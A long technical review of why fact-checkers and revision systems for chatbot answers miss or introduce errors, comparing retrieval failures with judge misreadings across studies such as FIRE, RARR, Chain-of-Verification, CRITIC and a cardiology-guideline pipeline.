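A checker can miss a false claim because the search doesn't find the evidence or because the judge misreads it. Searching again may fix the first problem but not the second, which needs a better judge. Overall recall doesn't show which remedy a system needs. Suppose a search finds decisive evidence against 50 of 100 false claims, and the judge reads 90 per cent of it correctly. The checker catches 45 errors. A perfect judge would raise that to 50, and a perfect search would raise it to 90. If the search instead finds evidence against 90 claims and the judge reads half of it correctly, the checker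 still catches 45, but a perfect search would raise that only to 50, and a perfect judge would raise it to 90.

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from a ChatGPT judge and found that 70 per cent were due to missing evidence. In another 17 per cent, other passages caused the error, and the judge gave the right verdict when given only the relevant one. Only one other verdict was still wrong when the judge had the relevant passage alone. Search therefore looks like the main problem, but a better retriever may not solve it. Switching between three retrievers with a small Llama judge changed the F1 scores by less than a point.

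### Easy and hard searches for the same claims

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, from November 2026, separates failures to find evidence from failures to read it correctly by checking the same 293 claims against a small store of evidence and then a very large one. The claims come from three datasets: FEVER; FEVER 2.0, whose claims people wrote to fool fact-checking systems; and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged the claims both times, reading at most eight passages per claim.

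The small stores held only evidence that human annotators had selected. They contained 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and a few questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search would find the right evidence in these stores. The full collections held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages.

The table shows what went wrong when the system searched once per claim. It covers only the 228 claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence.

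| Where the error arose | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed evidence in the collection | 0 | 28 |
| The system found the evidence but dropped some before judging | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had complete evidence but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The judge had received complete evidence in 90 per cent of the errors with the small stores and in 22 per cent with the full collections. Accuracy on all the claims fell from 81 per cent with the small stores to 62 per cent with the full collections on FEVER, from 74 to 57 per cent on FEVER 2.0, and from 65 to 36 per cent on AVeriTeC.

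When the system searched all of Wikipedia instead of the small stores, nearly all the accuracy it lost was on the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". It got 49 of these right with the small stores and 14 with all of Wikipedia. On the claims with recorded evidence, the judge made 27 errors in each test, even though it received complete evidence for 18 fewer claims when the system searched the full collection. This makes it doubtful that search causes most errors in realistic conditions.

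Those claims were easy with the small stores, which contained nothing on the subject for 39 of them. The full collection had pages on the subject, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict based on them. Qiu and colleagues' small judge had similar trouble with related but inconclusive passages. The team that tested the full collection did not check whether some of the definite verdicts were justified, so part of the loss may come from errors in the labels.

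On AVeriTeC, search and missing pages probably matter more. All 37 errors in the table's first row are AVeriTeC claims whose collection lacked a page that the annotators had cited. The collection held every cited page for 39 claims, but the search returned all the cited pages for only six of them. The system got 13 of those 39 claims right, compared with 26 when it was given the annotators' answers.

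But for AVeriTeC in the full collections, "complete evidence" means only that the judge received at least one passage from each cited page, even if that passage wasn't the useful one. Some of the 20 errors in the bottom row may therefore be search failures. The system was also right on 23 of the 60 claims with a missing page, so other pages can sometimes replace the cited ones.

### Correct verdicts that a rule overturned

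The system sometimes gives a wrong verdict on complete evidence for reasons other than misreading. With the small stores, it answered "not enough information" on 33 claims even though it had all the evidence and the annotators had reached a definite verdict. The judge gave that answer on 15 of them. On the other 18, the judge reached a definite verdict, but the program replaced it with "not enough information".

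The program applies four rules to each verdict, and changes any verdict that fails to "not enough information":

1. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge rated as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
2. For "supported", the judge must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
3. If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
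4. If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. But it entered "supported" as its verdict. No passage supported the claim, so the first rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". The same contradiction occurred in four more of the 18 cases. In all five, a program that took the verdict from the judge's ratings of the passages would have got the right answer.

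The fourth rule did the most harm, overturning ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. The program applied this rule to the claim that 35 per cent of revenue "goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. Together, the rules made ten correct verdicts wrong, corrected five, and changed nine from one wrong verdict to another. On AVeriTeC, they reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

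This damage may matter less for catching errors than for accuracy. A verdict of "not enough information" on a false claim counts as a failure in the accuracy figures, but a checker that flags every claim it can't support would still warn the user. With the small stores, the system labelled 42 of AVeriTeC's 66 false claims as refuted and 19 as lacking evidence. Flagging both groups catches at least 92 per cent of the false claims, with false alarms on 4 of the 21 true claims. In the Labor Day case, this rule flagged an error that would otherwise have been missed. The user would still get a poor explanation, since the warning would cite missing evidence when the checker had found a direct refutation.

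On the 15 claims that the judge itself left undecided, it often required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. For example, it did not divide two counts to check a percentage. It also, reasonably, did not rule out that a film was horror just because it was described as science fiction. Clearer instructions about which inferences to allow might help with these claims, but another search would not. These explanations are tentative because an AI model, Claude, proposed the categories and no human checked them independently.

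Using a larger judge doesn't reliably fix this either. In a separate test, ten judges from eight model families read identical passages, and each answered "not enough information" on between 8 and 38 per cent of the 215 claims that the annotators had settled. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave that answer least often, on 17 claims, compared with 37 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 28 for the 122-billion-parameter one. The team did not check whether the passages contained all the evidence, so some of these abstentions may have been correct.

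Judges can also pick one side when the evidence is mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines this error. When the judge had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling, it usually listed the counterevidence and then gave a verdict that contradicted it. Asking a judge to write out its reading of the evidence therefore does not guarantee that its verdict will follow from that reading.

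### More searching, little improvement

When the first search misses something, the obvious remedy is to search again. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* compared a single search with three more elaborate procedures on the full collections:

- **Gate:** the model looks at the passages, decides whether they are enough, and asks for a missing fact if they are not.
- **Question ledger:** the model writes up to three questions before searching, then follows up on those that remain open.
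- **Tool agent:** the model chooses its own searches, reads passages and decides which ones to give the judge.

| Procedure | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1.0–1.1 | 62% | 57% | 36% |
| Single search, repeated run | – | 66% | 52% | 38% |
| Gate | 2.3–2.7 | 65% | 56% | 34% |
| Question ledger | 4.6 | 63% | 57% | 37% |
| Tool agent | 7.7–10.9 | 66% | 52% | 42% |

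The second row shows the results of running the single search again. The judge received identical input on 292 of the 293 claims, yet 32 verdicts changed. Most of the apparent gains and losses from extra searching are no larger than this variation, so they mean little. In a later, more stable run, the gate improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, with more than twice the model calls. That improvement is far smaller than the 17 to 29 points lost by moving to the full collections.

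The agent's results suggest why more searching helped so little. It found complete evidence for 98 Wikipedia claims but passed all of it to the judge for only 85, whereas the single search delivered complete evidence for 109. On AVeriTeC the agent was 6 points more accurate, but with only 100 claims this could be chance. The team then tested it on 714 new Wikipedia claims, where it scored 1.5 points below the single search. Given the uncertainty in that result, the agent could be about 2 points better at most.

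All these procedures used the same small Qwen model, and a stronger one might plan its searches better. The team had used the 293 claims while developing the system, which could have affected the comparison in either direction. The claims did not come from chatbot answers, and none of the procedures searched the live web. The study therefore supports the advice that builders should measure search and judgement separately more strongly than it supports the conclusion that adaptive search is useless.

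### The judge's own beliefs

A judge also draws on what it learned in training when it reads the evidence. A 7-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian, whether it relied on memory, read other biographies by the model that made the claim, or was given Wikipedia passages. Min and colleagues blame the association between his name and the nationality. Because all three checks used the same model, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The example also doesn't show whether the judge ignored the passage that calls Oboh Canadian or never received it.

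Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this conflict by asking 13 judges to grade answers against a reference answer. They then swapped in a wrong reference that contradicted the answer the judge would have given from memory. The instructions stayed the same, so a judge that followed them would accept answers that matched the new reference and reject the others.

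On a set of science questions, replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent. Half the test answers matched the reference, so a judge could score about as well by rejecting everything. On another question set, the loss almost disappeared when the replacement references agreed with each judge's own belief. So the judges could do the task, but did it badly when the reference contradicted their own beliefs. Accuracy also fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

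Newer models did better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering lost 14 points, while the ordinary version lost 49. Larger models, more detailed instructions and requests to reason step by step did not reliably help.

The test is only indirect evidence about claim checking. Its judges compared two short answers instead of reading search results, and the replacement references were false, so the judges' beliefs were usually right. With a confident error, the judge's belief is wrong and the evidence is right. The test comes closest to this when an answer matches the judge's belief but not the reference. Accuracy fell most sharply in the opposite case, where judges rejected answers that matched the reference but not their belief. The overall losses may therefore overstate how readily a judge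 accepts a false claim that matches its belief.

Beliefs could also affect the search when the judge decides what to look for. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that a judge with a prior opinion may stop searching at the first weak confirmation or treat an unresolved detail as proof of a fault. The researchers supplied that opinion as a cue, and they offer this as an interpretation of their results, not a measured effect.

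The choice of judge therefore matters especially for confident errors. A judge that has learned the same wrong date for Solvang's survey as the chatbot may read the page about the 1958 photographs as confirming it. A judge from another model family may share the error, but Tan and colleagues' comparison of two models suggests this happens much less often.

### Letting a confident judge skip the search

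Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, save money by letting the judge decide whether a claim needs a search:

1. The judge reads the claim without any evidence. If it is confident, it gives a verdict, and otherwise it writes a search query.
2. Google returns snippets, and the judge reads the claim again together with everything found so far.
3. The judge gives a verdict or writes another query. When it reaches the limit on searches, it must give a verdict.

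With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, FIRE reduced model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5 compared with the average of earlier systems. Checking 559 claims cost $0.14 for the model and $0.20 for searches, compared with $0.43 and $2.93 for SAFE. At about a tenth of a cent per search, $0.20 pays for roughly 200 searches, so at least six in ten claims were checked without a search.

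The paper reports that FIRE performs about as well as other systems, but its results on false claims are more mixed. The table shows error recall on three sets of claims, including the set from FacTool's tests with 56 false claims:

| Set of claims | Judge | SAFE | FIRE | FIRE with search switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 59% | 48% |
| FacTool-QA | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | 54% |
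| FELM-WK | GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| FELM-WK | GPT-4o | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| BingCheck | GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 67% | 57% |
| BingCheck | GPT-4o | 60% | 67% | 64% |

On FacTool-QA with GPT-4o-mini, FIRE missed 23 of the 56 false claims and SAFE missed 12, but FIRE wrongly flagged only 12 per cent of the true claims, compared with 18 per cent for SAFE. On the other two sets the systems were closer, and searching made less difference. Xie and colleagues suggest that FacTool-QA contains rarer facts, while the models already contain much of the knowledge that the other two sets test. FIRE's rule therefore seems to do more harm on rarer facts, which people have more reason to want checked, than on common knowledge.

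The team also tried making the judge search at least once for every claim in *Factcheck-Bench*. Error recall rose from 74 to 78 per cent, which means the judge caught about six more of the 159 false claims. The false-alarm rate also rose, from 16 to 19 per cent, and search costs almost doubled. The team kept the original rule because the overall scores did not improve. Someone mainly concerned about missed errors could reasonably choose the forced search.

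The judge's confidence also depended on whether it could write out its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini decided most BingCheck claims without searching when it could, but searched for most of them when it had to answer without doing so. The available evidence was the same in both cases, so the judge's confidence is a doubtful guide to which claims need checking.

FIRE's test results don't include a separate recall figure for confident errors, but an invented example shows how its rule can affect the number caught. Suppose the search can find decisive evidence against 70 of 100 confident errors. A judge reads that evidence correctly 90 per cent of the time if it had no initial verdict on the claim, and 60 per cent if it initially judged the error true. It passes claims for which it has no evidence. Under FIRE's rule, it skips the search for every error it initially judged true and searches for all the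 others.

| Judge | Errors the judge also believes | Caught if it always searches | Caught if it skips when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the chatbot | 80 | 46 | 13 |
| Model from another family | 10 | 61 | 57 |

Under these assumptions, skipping searches only slightly reduces the benefit of checking if the judge rarely shares the chatbot's errors, but removes most of it if the judge often does. Xie and colleagues traced 16 of 135 failed checks to errors in the judge's own knowledge and another 30 to missing or wrong evidence, such as a page stating that the Amazon has more than 430 species of mammal when the correct number was 427. Searching for every claim would prevent some failures of the first kind but could add to the second.

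### Removing the search altogether

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) compared checking with and without retrieval on a subject that its model knew poorly. The system listens to conversations, such as those at traffic stops, and checks statements about the law against Florida and Texas statutes and summaries of federal cases. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters labels each claim supported, contradicted or not covered. The team counted it as a serious error when the system labelled a true claim contradicted or a false claim supported.

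The system made 5 serious errors with retrieval and 20 without it on 141 legal claims, and the same numbers on 148 claims about allergies. In most of the serious allergy errors without retrieval, the system rejected guidance that was true but recent, such as a 2023 change to the advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies. The model's knowledge was out of date in these cases, and it could not have discovered this from memory alone. The team wrote all the test claims, so results may differ on real speech.

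With retrieval, the system made fewer serious errors but also refuted fewer false claims. It correctly labelled 44 of the 59 false legal claims "contradicted" without retrieval and 39 with it. Of the remaining 20 claims in the retrieval test, it labelled 16 "not covered" and 4 "supported". A tool that also flagged claims labelled "not covered" would catch 55 of the 59 false claims, with false alarms on 8 of the 66 true ones. Retrieval helped mainly by stopping the model from making confident statements about rules it did not know.

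The design of the judging step mattered almost as much as the search. CLAIMGATE's model must restate the claim, choose one of the retrieved rules, quote the deciding words, and state whether the claim and the rule match. A program then turns that answer into the verdict, which prevents contradictions like the one in the Labor Day case. When the model gave the verdict directly, serious errors rose from 5 to 13, mostly because it misread claims containing words such as "can't" or "only".

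Better retrieval alone would not have removed every serious error. When the team made sure that the model always read the correct rule among others, accuracy rose from 80 to 86 per cent, but the system still made 7 serious errors. In the original run, it accepted the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. Forcha and colleagues note that a few lines of code comparing the two numbers would have caught this.

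## Does rewriting an answer from retrieved evidence correct stable errors?

Some systems revise answers as well as flagging false claims. In post-hoc revision, a system searches for evidence after the chatbot has finished its answer, then rewrites the answer to agree with what it finds. This can correct a false claim, delete it, or soften it until it no longer conflicts with the evidence, but it can also make a true claim false. Stable errors (also called confident errors) are the hardest test, because a model relying only on its own knowledge would repeat them when rewriting.

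### Editing only on disagreement

In *RARR* (2023), Gao, Dai and colleagues describe a system that revises text from any language model:

1. A model reads the text and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages through Google.
3. It divides the pages into overlapping snippets of four sentences and keeps the one most relevant to the question.
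4. A model works out how the text would answer the question and how the snippet would, then decides whether the two agree.
5. If they disagree, a model picks out the words at fault and rewrites the text with as few changes as possible. Otherwise the text stays as it is.
6. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

The system repeats steps 4 to 6 for every snippet, each time on the latest version of the text. It then lists up to five snippets as sources.

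If a chatbot dates Marit Solvang's survey to 1958, RARR searches for when she led it, finds the page that gives 1953, and changes only the year. Searching with a neutral question can find evidence that a search for the claim itself misses. One test text stated that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article repeating it, but a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article in which South Carolina had overtaken California.

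Gao and colleagues score a revision on two measures. Attribution, *A*, is the share of sentences that the listed snippets fully support, according to human annotators. Preservation, *P*, compares the original text *x* with the revised text *y*:

*P* = *I* × max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0)

*I* is 1 if the revision completely keeps the original intent and 0 if it does not. Lev is the number of single characters that an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn *x* into *y*. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

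F1AP = 2*AP* / (*A* + *P*)

In the Solvang biography, changing 1958 to 1953 raises attribution from 50 to 100 per cent. Preservation is 99 per cent, because the edit changes only one of the 167 characters in the two checkable sentences. Deleting the second sentence would also raise attribution to 100 per cent, but annotators would probably judge that the text had lost part of its intent, and preservation would then be zero.

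The table shows the results for three kinds of text. The last column gives the score the original text would get unedited, calculated from the published figures.

| Text | Attribution before and after RARR | Preservation | F1AP, RARR | F1AP, EFEC | F1AP, no edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 | 17.1 | 52.3 |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 | 7.1 | 39.4 |
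| Replies in a dialogue | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 | 31.9 | 23.3 |

EFEC, an older editor trained on Wikipedia, raised attribution more than RARR did, but often by reducing a whole passage to one sentence. RARR kept much more of the text, yet more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. On factual answers, it scored less than 5 points higher than leaving the answers unedited. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, their edits scored 93.6.

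### Agreement with a source does not make a claim true

These scores don't show how many false claims RARR corrected. An unsupported sentence may be true, and Gao and colleagues stress that attribution doesn't guarantee correctness, since the source may be wrong. If a web page repeats the 1958 date, the uncorrected biography gets a full attribution score. If the biography gives the right date and the page gives a wrong one, RARR will replace the right date with the wrong one, and the biography's attribution score will rise.

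A reliable page can also mislead the editor. One text given to RARR correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search found a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. In another text, RARR correctly changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but did not change the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

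The agreement check in step 4 prevents some of this damage. Without it, RARR edits the text to fit every snippet, relevant or not. In one case, it changed the explanation of how the crown-of-thorns starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef from ocean currents to ships' ballast water, because a general page on invasive species had mentioned ballast water. Even with the check, RARR edited about one in ten of the factual answers that already had almost complete support.

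One of the paper's tests does measure correctness, by having the model extract a short answer to the original question from each revised text. RARR's revisions made these answers roughly 5 per cent more accurate on factual questions. On questions that needed a chain of reasoning, accuracy fell with every revision system tested, by up to 2.6 per cent.

### Contradiction triggers an edit, but silence does not

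RARR can correct a stable error as easily as a random one if the search finds a page that contradicts the claim and the model in step 4 reads that page correctly. The tests of judges showed that a model that makes the same error itself may misread the page.

If the chatbot writes that Solvang spent the winter of 1962 in Chile, RARR searches for where she spent it and finds pages that don't mention that winter. Nothing in the retrieved snippet contradicts the claim, so RARR keeps it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it can't attribute, including some hallucinations. In the earlier invented example of an obscure person, a checker that flagged only the claims that search results contradicted missed most errors, and RARR would correct no more errors than such a checker catches.

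The user may not notice the difference, because a revised answer comes with a list of sources, which can make the Chile claim look checked. Gao and colleagues recommend marking the parts that no source supports.

*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) also describes a system that leaves a claim unchanged when the search results don't address it. The system splits the answer into separate facts and searches for each one, which may turn up more contradictions. But its verifier can output only "conflict" or "no conflict", and the system edits only when there is a conflict.

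*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), which concerns systems that work with images as well as text, takes the opposite approach. Its repair instructions apply only to claims that an earlier step has flagged as risky. The model must correct a flagged claim that contradicts the input, keep one that the input supports, and remove one that it can't verify or replace. This rule would remove the Chile claim, but it would also remove a true claim about Solvang that nobody had written down.

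### A model that checks itself

Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe, works without any search. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use one model for all four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft where the new answers conflict with it.

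In the "factored" version, the model answers each question separately, without the draft in its context. Leaving out the draft matters because models tend to repeat errors in their context.

Suppose the model writes in its draft that Solvang was born in 1921, surveyed the glacier in 1958 and taught at the University of Bergen. The birth year is right, but the survey was in 1953 and she taught in Oslo. The model has learned the wrong survey date and will give it every time, while its answers about the other two facts vary.

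| Draft | Question | The model's new answer | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed the glacier in 1958 (false) | When did Solvang lead the survey? | 1958 | Still wrong |
| Taught in Bergen (false) | Where did Solvang teach? | Oslo | Corrected |
| Born in 1921 (true) | When was Solvang born? | 1912 | Now wrong |

The model gives the wrong survey date twice, so CoVe finds no conflict and the error remains. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns that CoVe may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data. However, CoVe can correct an error that depends on the wording of the original question if its own question gets the right answer.

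CoVe did well in its own tests, which used Llama 65B, a model from early 2023. One task was to list people of a given profession born in a given city. About 17 per cent of the names in the model's first lists were right, but when it answered a separate question about each name, about 70 per cent of its answers were right. The model therefore had enough knowledge to correct many of its errors, and CoVe is best suited to errors of this kind.

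The next table shows how many right and wrong items remained. The biography figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the average number of facts by the share that an automatic version of FActScore marked as supported.

| Task | Wrong items, before and after | Right items, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | 2.95 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.38 |
| Members of a Wikipedia category | 4.05 → 1.52 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
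| Facts in a biography | 7.3 → 3.5 | 9.3 → 8.8 |

The first row is for the version that worked best on that task, in which the model answers all the questions together without seeing the draft. The second row is for the factored version, and the third adds a separate step that compares each new answer with the draft. CoVe removed between half and three quarters of the wrong items. It also lost more than a third of the right answers on the first task, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right answers relatively small. The counts don't distinguish corrected items from deleted ones, but the shorter lists and biographies suggest that CoVe often removed errors without replacing them.

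Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions, which the model tended to answer with "yes" whether or not the stated fact was true. On very rare facts, PerplexityAI, which searches the web, still did better than CoVe.

### The same method with and without search

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) test more directly what search adds. Their system drafts an answer to a question, searches Google, writes a critique of the draft, and then corrects it, for up to three rounds. They also ran it without search, so the model had to write its own evidence. The table gives the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, on 500 questions from each of three sets.

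| Question set | First answer | Corrected without search | Corrected with search | With search, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |

Search accounts for most of the improvement. With an older OpenAI model, correcting answers without search lowered the score on AmbigNQ from 44.2 to 42.0.

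For the last column, the team let the system correct only answers that were wrong, so the difference between the last two columns estimates the damage done by changing right ones. By this estimate, the system corrected 37 per cent of the wrong answers on AmbigNQ, 30 per cent on TriviaQA and 17 per cent on HotpotQA, but spoiled 15, 8 and 12 per cent of the right ones, respectively. On TriviaQA, the corrections added 8 points, but the system lost almost 6 of those by changing right answers.

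The damage may be somewhat lower than this, because exact matching counts a right answer as wrong if the new wording differs from the reference. The system could also correct an answer in one round and spoil it in the next, which this calculation would count as both a correction and a loss.

### Editing errors that people have already marked

All these systems have to find an error before they can correct it. Min and colleagues tested the correction step alone. They gave ChatGPT sentences with errors from the biographies in their FActScore data and asked it to edit them. In the easiest condition, ChatGPT also received three Wikipedia passages and a list of the sentence's atomic claims, each labelled true or false by a human.

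They compared the words that ChatGPT added with the words that human editors had added to the same sentence, leaving out punctuation and common words such as "the". Precision is the share of ChatGPT's new words that the human also added, and recall is the share of the human's new words that ChatGPT added. The table shows the F1 of the two:

| Help given to the editor | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
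|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Human labels | 12.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 21.8 | 16.8 | 13.5 |
| Passages and human labels | 30.4 | 28.3 | 23.6 |

Even with perfect information about what was false, the editor's new words matched the human's poorly. Labels without passages helped little, because marking a date as wrong doesn't supply the right one. With the labels, ChatGPT returned the sentence unchanged or answered that it had no errors 3.9 per cent of the time, down from 37.3 per cent.

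The F1 score penalises many valid edits, so an F1 of 30 does not mean that ChatGPT corrected 30 per cent of the errors. Suppose a human changes "in 1958" to "in 1953", and ChatGPT writes "in the summer of 1953", which the source supports. Two of ChatGPT's added words count, "summer" and "1953", and only "1953" matches, so the F1 is 67. If the human changes "Bergen" to "Oslo" and ChatGPT writes "the country's capital", the edit is right but scores zero. An editor that deletes the false claim also scores zero if the human replaced it.

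Min and colleagues therefore added a second score that allows for paraphrase. It uses a measure *s* of how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If *X* is the original sentence, *G* the human edit and *E* the model's edit, the score is

max(0, (*s*(*G*, *E*) − *s*(*G*, *X*)) / (1 − *s*(*G*, *X*)))

This score is the share of the distance between the original and the human edit that the model's edit closes. With passages and labels, it was 25.5, 19.3 and 15.9 per cent on the three sets. Different wording is therefore unlikely to fully explain the low F1, although similarity scores are crude when the only error is one digit in a date. Neither score measures how many false claims the model corrected.

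### When deletion is the right edit

Some false claims have no correct version. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, divide errors into six types. An editor can usually repair two of these, a wrong name or date and a wrong relation (such as "acquired" for "was acquired by"), by changing a few words. The researchers recommend removing the other four types, which are sentences that are wrong as a whole, invented things, opinions and unverifiable statements. The two repairable types made up 47 per cent of errors in ChatGPT's answers, so a perfect editor following this rule would delete more errors than it corrected.

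The editing model FAVA was trained on about 35,000 passages into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted errors. Each training example included a reference passage with the original facts, but a search on an obscure subject may not find such a passage. FAVA's edits raised the automatic FActScore by 3.3 points for ChatGPT's answers and by 4.4 and 9.3 points for those of two small Alpaca models. *FRED* (2025) applies a similar approach to financial text.

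A rise in FActScore can't show whether FAVA corrected errors or deleted them. Correcting the survey date in the Solvang biography raises its score from 86 to 100 per cent, but so does deleting the date, even along with three true claims. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report both how many claims gained support and how much of the supported content remained.

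*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three repairs on 916 answers written from documents. One deletes an unsupported claim, another replaces it with a sentence from the source, and the third has a model rewrite it. When a claim combined an unsupported date with a supported detail, deletion removed both, while the other two repairs kept the detail. But replacement could change the subject. In one answer, it replaced a claim about the ambiance with a sentence about the menu, which the paper's measures counted as retained content.

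All three repairs reduced the share of answers that AI judges labelled as containing hallucinations, but the judges disagreed so widely that it is unclear how many errors remained. After the model's rewrites, one judge still found hallucinations in 65 per cent of answers and another in 98 per cent.

### The fate of each claim

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) followed each claim through the process in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims the smaller model judged refuted, for up to three rounds. As in RARR, claims that the passages neither supported nor refuted stayed in the answer.

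The researchers ran this three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines. They then reviewed all 606 flags by hand and found that they covered 160 distinct claims. A doctor confirmed all the errors they classed as real.

| Type of flagged claim | Distinct claims | Ended correct | Weakened | Rewritten into an error | Unchanged, unresolved or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 59 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
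| Agreed with the guidelines | 75 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 25 |
| Correct according to another source | 18 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| From another version of a guideline | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The system corrected 64 per cent of the real errors it flagged and softened another 14 per cent. But it also flagged 75 claims that agreed with the guidelines, and its rewrites made 15 of them wrong. When the checker rejects a true claim, the rewriting model can pass the check only by changing or weakening that claim. GPT-5.4, used as a second judge, would not have flagged 45.5 per cent of the cases in which rewriting did harm, so requiring two judges to agree before a claim is rewritten might prevent almost half of them.

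The paper reports that genuine errors remained in 32 of 1,920 final answers, or 1.7 per cent. That figure counts only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. The results implied that about 3.2 per cent of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 errors, compared with the 284 that the checker caught. If so, the checker caught about 39 per cent of the errors, and the system corrected roughly a quarter of the total. The sample was small, and the true share could plausibly be from 15 to 48 per cent.

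Many of the errors looked like errors a model repeats. Masimov and colleagues attribute them mostly to drift, such as recalling a value from an older guideline or a neighbouring threshold. Two different answers put the threshold for a type of rapid heartbeat at 175 beats per minute, when the guideline gives 170. The checker accepted the claim both times, although simply comparing the numbers would probably have caught the error, as with the Texas speed limit.

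### Indirect evidence on stable errors

None of these revision studies reports separate correction rates for stable and unstable errors, as identified by asking the model the same question repeatedly. The closest evidence is still the re-test by Kim and colleagues, in which only the methods that used external knowledge corrected more than a few persistent errors.

CRITIC's results allow a second estimate. Gou and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer each question ten times and took the most common answer. On AmbigNQ, this vote was right on 52.6 per cent of the 500 questions, and CRITIC with search was right on 62.0 per cent. CRITIC must therefore have been right on at least 47 questions that the vote got wrong, or about a fifth of the vote's errors. The same calculation gives at least 7 per cent on HotpotQA and no minimum on TriviaQA, where the vote did slightly better than CRITIC. Some of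 these errors may not have been stable, because the most common answer can be wrong even when some of the ten answers are right.

The three runs in the cardiology study probably don't allow a direct comparison of stable and occasional errors. Of the errors the system caught, it flagged more than half in only one run and about 12 per cent in all three. But each run appears to have started from a newly written answer, so an error flagged once may have occurred only once, or it may have occurred every time and the system missed it twice.

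Researchers could compare these directly by extending the test described earlier for checkers. They would revise the stable errors, unstable errors and stable true statements with search on and then off, and record whether each claim ended up correct, deleted, weakened or wrong. For stable errors, they would also need to record whether the search found a contradiction, because an error that no page mentions needs a different remedy from one that the editor left in despite a page contradicting it.
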